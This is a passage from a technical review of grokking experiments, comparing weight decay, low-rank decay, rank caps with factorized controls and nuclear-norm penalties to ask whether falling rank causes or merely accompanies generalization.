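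The penalty also has to favor the kind of simplicity that the right solution has. When Notsawo and colleagues used weight decay on the list of 100 numbers, starting from large weights, the test error dropped suddenly long after the model had fitted its data, but the model still settled on a wrong answer. They call this "grokking without understanding". Similarly, a sparsity penalty failed to recover low-rank matrices unless they were also extremely sparse.

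### Too much pressure

A strong enough penalty stops a network from fitting its training data at all. Ootani took networks of about 12,000 parameters that had already trained on ordinary text and measured how often they grokked addition modulo 10 at different strengths of weight decay. A run counted as grokked if its test accuracy reached 70%.

| Weight decay | Runs that grokked | Average best test accuracy |
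|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 42% |
| 0.01 | 27% | 40% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 82% |
| 1 | 0% | 2% |

The first two rates are too close to distinguish. Ootani reports ten runs per setting, but ten runs can't produce a rate of 27%. With a stricter threshold of 80%, the four rates are 20%, 17%, 70% and 0%, so the rise and collapse don't depend on the cutoff. Guessing among ten digits would give 10% accuracy, so the networks with the strongest decay had apparently stopped giving sensible answers rather than falling back on a memorized table.

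The fully connected network of Mehendale and Chopra shows what happens to rank over a similar range. These runs used cross-entropy loss and a learning rate of 0.01:

| Weight decay | Grokking onset | Final effective rank, first weight matrix |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10,100 | 71 |
| 0.03 | 4,500 | 99 |
| 0.1 | 2,300 | 116 |
| 0.3 | never | 1 |
| 1 | never | 1 |

Increasing weight decay up to 0.1 made the network grok sooner but left it with a higher effective rank, so pressure toward simplicity can speed up grokking without making the final network simpler by this measure. At 0.3 and above, the networks had the lowest rank but learned nothing. Their weights shrank almost to zero and their test accuracy stayed at chance.

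AdamW multiplies weight decay by the learning rate, so the same decay setting can be harmless in one experiment and ruinous in another. In Mehendale and Chopra's transformer, which groks, a decay of 1 shrinks the weights by 0.1% per step. At Ootani's learning rate of 0.003, it shrinks them by 0.3% per step. The fully connected network collapsed when its weights shrank at this same rate.

### Low-rank decay in a normalized transformer

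Ordinary weight decay shrinks all of a matrix's singular values by the same proportion. Halving 5, 2 and 1 gives 2.5, 1 and 0.5, which has the same effective rank, whereas subtracting 1 from each gives 4, 1 and 0, which removes a direction. *Low-Rank Decay for Grokking in Scale-Invariant Transformers* (Li, 2026) used this kind of subtraction in a two-layer transformer that normalizes its attention queries and keys. Because of that normalization, the overall scale of the query and key matrices doesn't affect the network's answers, so shrinking them in proportion can't simplify what it computes.

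On 40% of the pairs for addition modulo 97, low-rank decay cut the rank of the query and key matrices from about 35 to 3 within 500 steps. Test accuracy passed 95% within 3,000 steps. With ordinary decay, rank stayed at about 25 and accuracy below 50% over the same period. (The rank here is the stable rank, the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest of them.)

This result is the best evidence that compressing a network early can make grokking happen sooner, but it is preliminary. Li notes that it still needs to be repeated with many seeds and that it doesn't establish a causal link between rank and generalization. Ordinary decay also applied to the embeddings, while low-rank decay did not, so the two groups differed in more than rank. A low query rank may also be weak evidence about the network's algorithm, because in Mehendale and Chopra's one-layer transformers the query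 matrix had four directions whether or not the network grokked.

### Why a rank cap needs a factorized control

Mehendale and Chopra constrained a weight matrix directly by writing it as a product, W = AB, where A has r columns and B has r rows. This limits W to at most r independent directions throughout training.

Writing a matrix as a product changes training even when r is large enough to impose no limit. Take a single weight w = ab, and let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to w. A small gradient step on a and b changes w by about

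−ηg(a² + b²),

compared with −ηg for an ordinary weight. With a = b = 3, the weight moves 18 times as far as usual, and with a = b = 0.1, it moves a fiftieth as far. Weight decay changes too. It now penalizes a² + b², which is never less than 2|ab|, so it acts like a penalty on the absolute value of w. For matrices, the same argument turns weight decay on A and B into a penalty on the nuclear norm of W. A factorized matrix is therefore already under pressure toward low rank before anyone caps it.

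In the fully connected network with squared loss, using a factorized matrix without a rank limit as the control reverses the conclusion:

| First weight matrix | Average grokking onset |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 12,483 |
| Factorized, no limit | 1,667 |
| Factorized, at most 64 directions | 2,450 |
| Factorized, at most 32 directions | 4,133 |
| Factorized, at most 16 directions | none within 100,000 steps |

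The apparent speed-up from a cap of 32 comes entirely from the factorization. With the cap, the network groks three times as fast as the ordinary network but takes 2.5 times as long as the factorized control. Factorization had a similar effect on multiplication modulo 97 and addition modulo 113.

Low rank doesn't explain why the factorized control was fast, either. Its effective rank dipped to 77 early in training, then rose to its maximum of about 106 at the onset of grokking. Mehendale and Chopra attribute the speed-up to the altered gradient steps, since a weight decay of 0.01 barely penalizes the nuclear norm.

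The capped runs also show that ordinary training doesn't find the lowest-rank solution. A network capped at 32 directions reached 99.5% test accuracy, but the ordinary network needed 89 directions after training to keep 99% of its accuracy.

### Rank caps in the transformer

The transformer is a fairer test of whether low rank helps, because its final solution uses few directions. It needs about 13 in the matrix leading into the feed-forward layer and 8 in the embedding, so caps of 16, 24 and 32 leave room for the solution in both. Mehendale and Chopra capped one matrix at a time, with five runs per setting:

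| Matrix | Cap | Runs that grokked | Average onset of those runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None factorized | none | 5 of 5 | 10,500 |
| Feed-forward input | none | 5 of 5 | 14,100 |
| Feed-forward input | 32 | 5 of 5 | 14,350 |
| Feed-forward input | 24 | 4 of 5 | 16,312 |
| Feed-forward input | 16 | 3 of 5 | 16,417 |
| Feed-forward input | 8 | 1 of 5 | 12,500 |
| Embedding | none | 5 of 5 | 18,050 |
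| Embedding | 32 | 1 of 5 | 15,750 |
| Embedding | 24 | 4 of 5 | 16,312 |
| Embedding | 16 | 0 of 5 | – |
| Embedding | 8 | 0 of 5 | – |

For the feed-forward matrix, a cap of 32 made no difference. Caps of 24 and 16 seem to have delayed grokking, and three of those ten runs never grokked. The averages exclude runs that had not grokked by step 25,000, so they understate the delay for caps where runs failed. This is also why the cap of 8 appears to give an early onset, as its average includes only one run.

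Capping the embedding hindered grokking more, and 15 of the 20 capped runs failed to grok in that time. The uncapped control already took 18,050 steps on average, so a 40% delay would have pushed a typical run past the end of training. Four runs grokked at a cap of 24 but only one at the looser cap of 32, though with five runs per setting, chance could explain much of that difference. Across all settings, no cap reliably sped up grokking compared with its control.

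### Compressing with a penalty before the onset

Mehendale and Chopra also compressed the fully connected network without factorizing it, by adding a nuclear-norm penalty on the first weight matrix from the start of training. By step 11,500, before the usual onset of grokking, the matrix's effective rank was 79, compared with 116 without the penalty. The average onset moved from step 12,700 to step 16,200. If low rank helped the network find the algorithm, grokking should have come sooner, not later.

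Only one of the five penalty strengths tested was informative. Weaker penalties barely changed the onset or the final rank, and stronger ones prevented learning. At that one strength, effective rank later rose from 79 to 101, so the penalized network ended up using more directions than it had before it generalized. This makes sense with squared loss, because matching the targets takes every Fourier component, so the penalty in this network pushed it away from the solution it was being trained toward.

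This also makes the delay compatible with Notsawo and colleagues' finding that a nuclear-norm penalty sped up grokking. Their network, like the transformer, uses a shared embedding for both numbers, so its solution may well have low rank. The squared-loss network also groks at nearly the same time with or without weight decay, which suggests that it depends little on pressure toward simplicity. The delayed onset shows that compressing a network early doesn't always help, but it is little evidence about networks whose final solution has low rank.

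### Mechanism or signature

DeMoss and colleagues call the complexity transition the central mechanism of grokking, and Mehendale and Chopra call compression its signature, but the two claims are about different quantities. DeMoss and colleagues use complexity to mean the length of the network's description, and they argue that small norms and low rank are only particular ways for a network to be simple. Mehendale and Chopra cap and penalize only rank.

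A network with a rank cap can still have enough capacity to memorize its training answers. Capping the transformer's feed-forward input matrix at rank 16 leaves 16 × (128 + 512) = 10,240 adjustable numbers. The 2,822 training answers take about 18,600 bits to store, so this matrix could in principle hold them all at about 1.8 bits per number, and the other matrices have no cap. A capped network can therefore have low rank and still need a long description, so its failure to grok sooner doesn't refute the broader claim about complexity.

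But if every failed test is blamed on the measure of complexity used, the claim that complexity drives grokking becomes impossible to refute. It needs a testable prediction, such as that shortening a network's description early makes it grok sooner than a suitable control. Experimenters could help test this with DeMoss and colleagues' regularizer by varying its noise and rank penalty separately. The existing comparison with unregularized networks shows only that regularization matters, which is also consistent with compression being a sign of grokking rather than its cause.

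*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* argues for a narrower version of the mechanism view, in which weight decay pushes a network to generalize by lowering its rank. It reports that no low-rank solution seems to develop without weight decay. But when the networks trained on 90% of the data, they generalized without weight decay, and generalization still coincided with low effective rank. Generalization in that case did not require explicit pressure on rank, and the fall in rank could have been a result of generalizing.

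The case for "signature" also has a weakness, because a hard cap on rank may prevent training from finding even a low-rank solution. A random embedding of 97 numbers in 128 dimensions contains all 48 frequencies. A random embedding limited to 16 directions captures only about a sixth of each wave's squared size and has room for at most eight complete frequencies. The final solution uses about four, but training may need to select them from a larger set. The cap also interferes with memorization. Uncapped transformers depend on 27 to 53 directions per matrix before the transition, so a network might have to pass through a high-rank stage to reach a low-rank solution.

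Low-rank decay avoids this problem because training can rebuild any direction needed to lower the loss, as Li points out. That could be why it appeared to help where the caps did not. A fairer cap experiment would let the transformer memorize without a cap, then reduce one matrix to its strongest directions. The control would factorize the same matrix at the same step but keep all its directions.

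Current evidence better supports calling the fall in rank a signature of grokking than a cause. Capping rank did not reliably speed up grokking compared with the controls, and the only result in favor of early compression has not yet been repeated. But the caps test only whether low rank is enough to make grokking happen earlier, not whether the transformer could grok without compressing, since the capped matrices and their factorized controls all ended at an effective rank of 8 to 12. Testing that would require a penalty that keeps the transformer's rank high while weight decay stays on.
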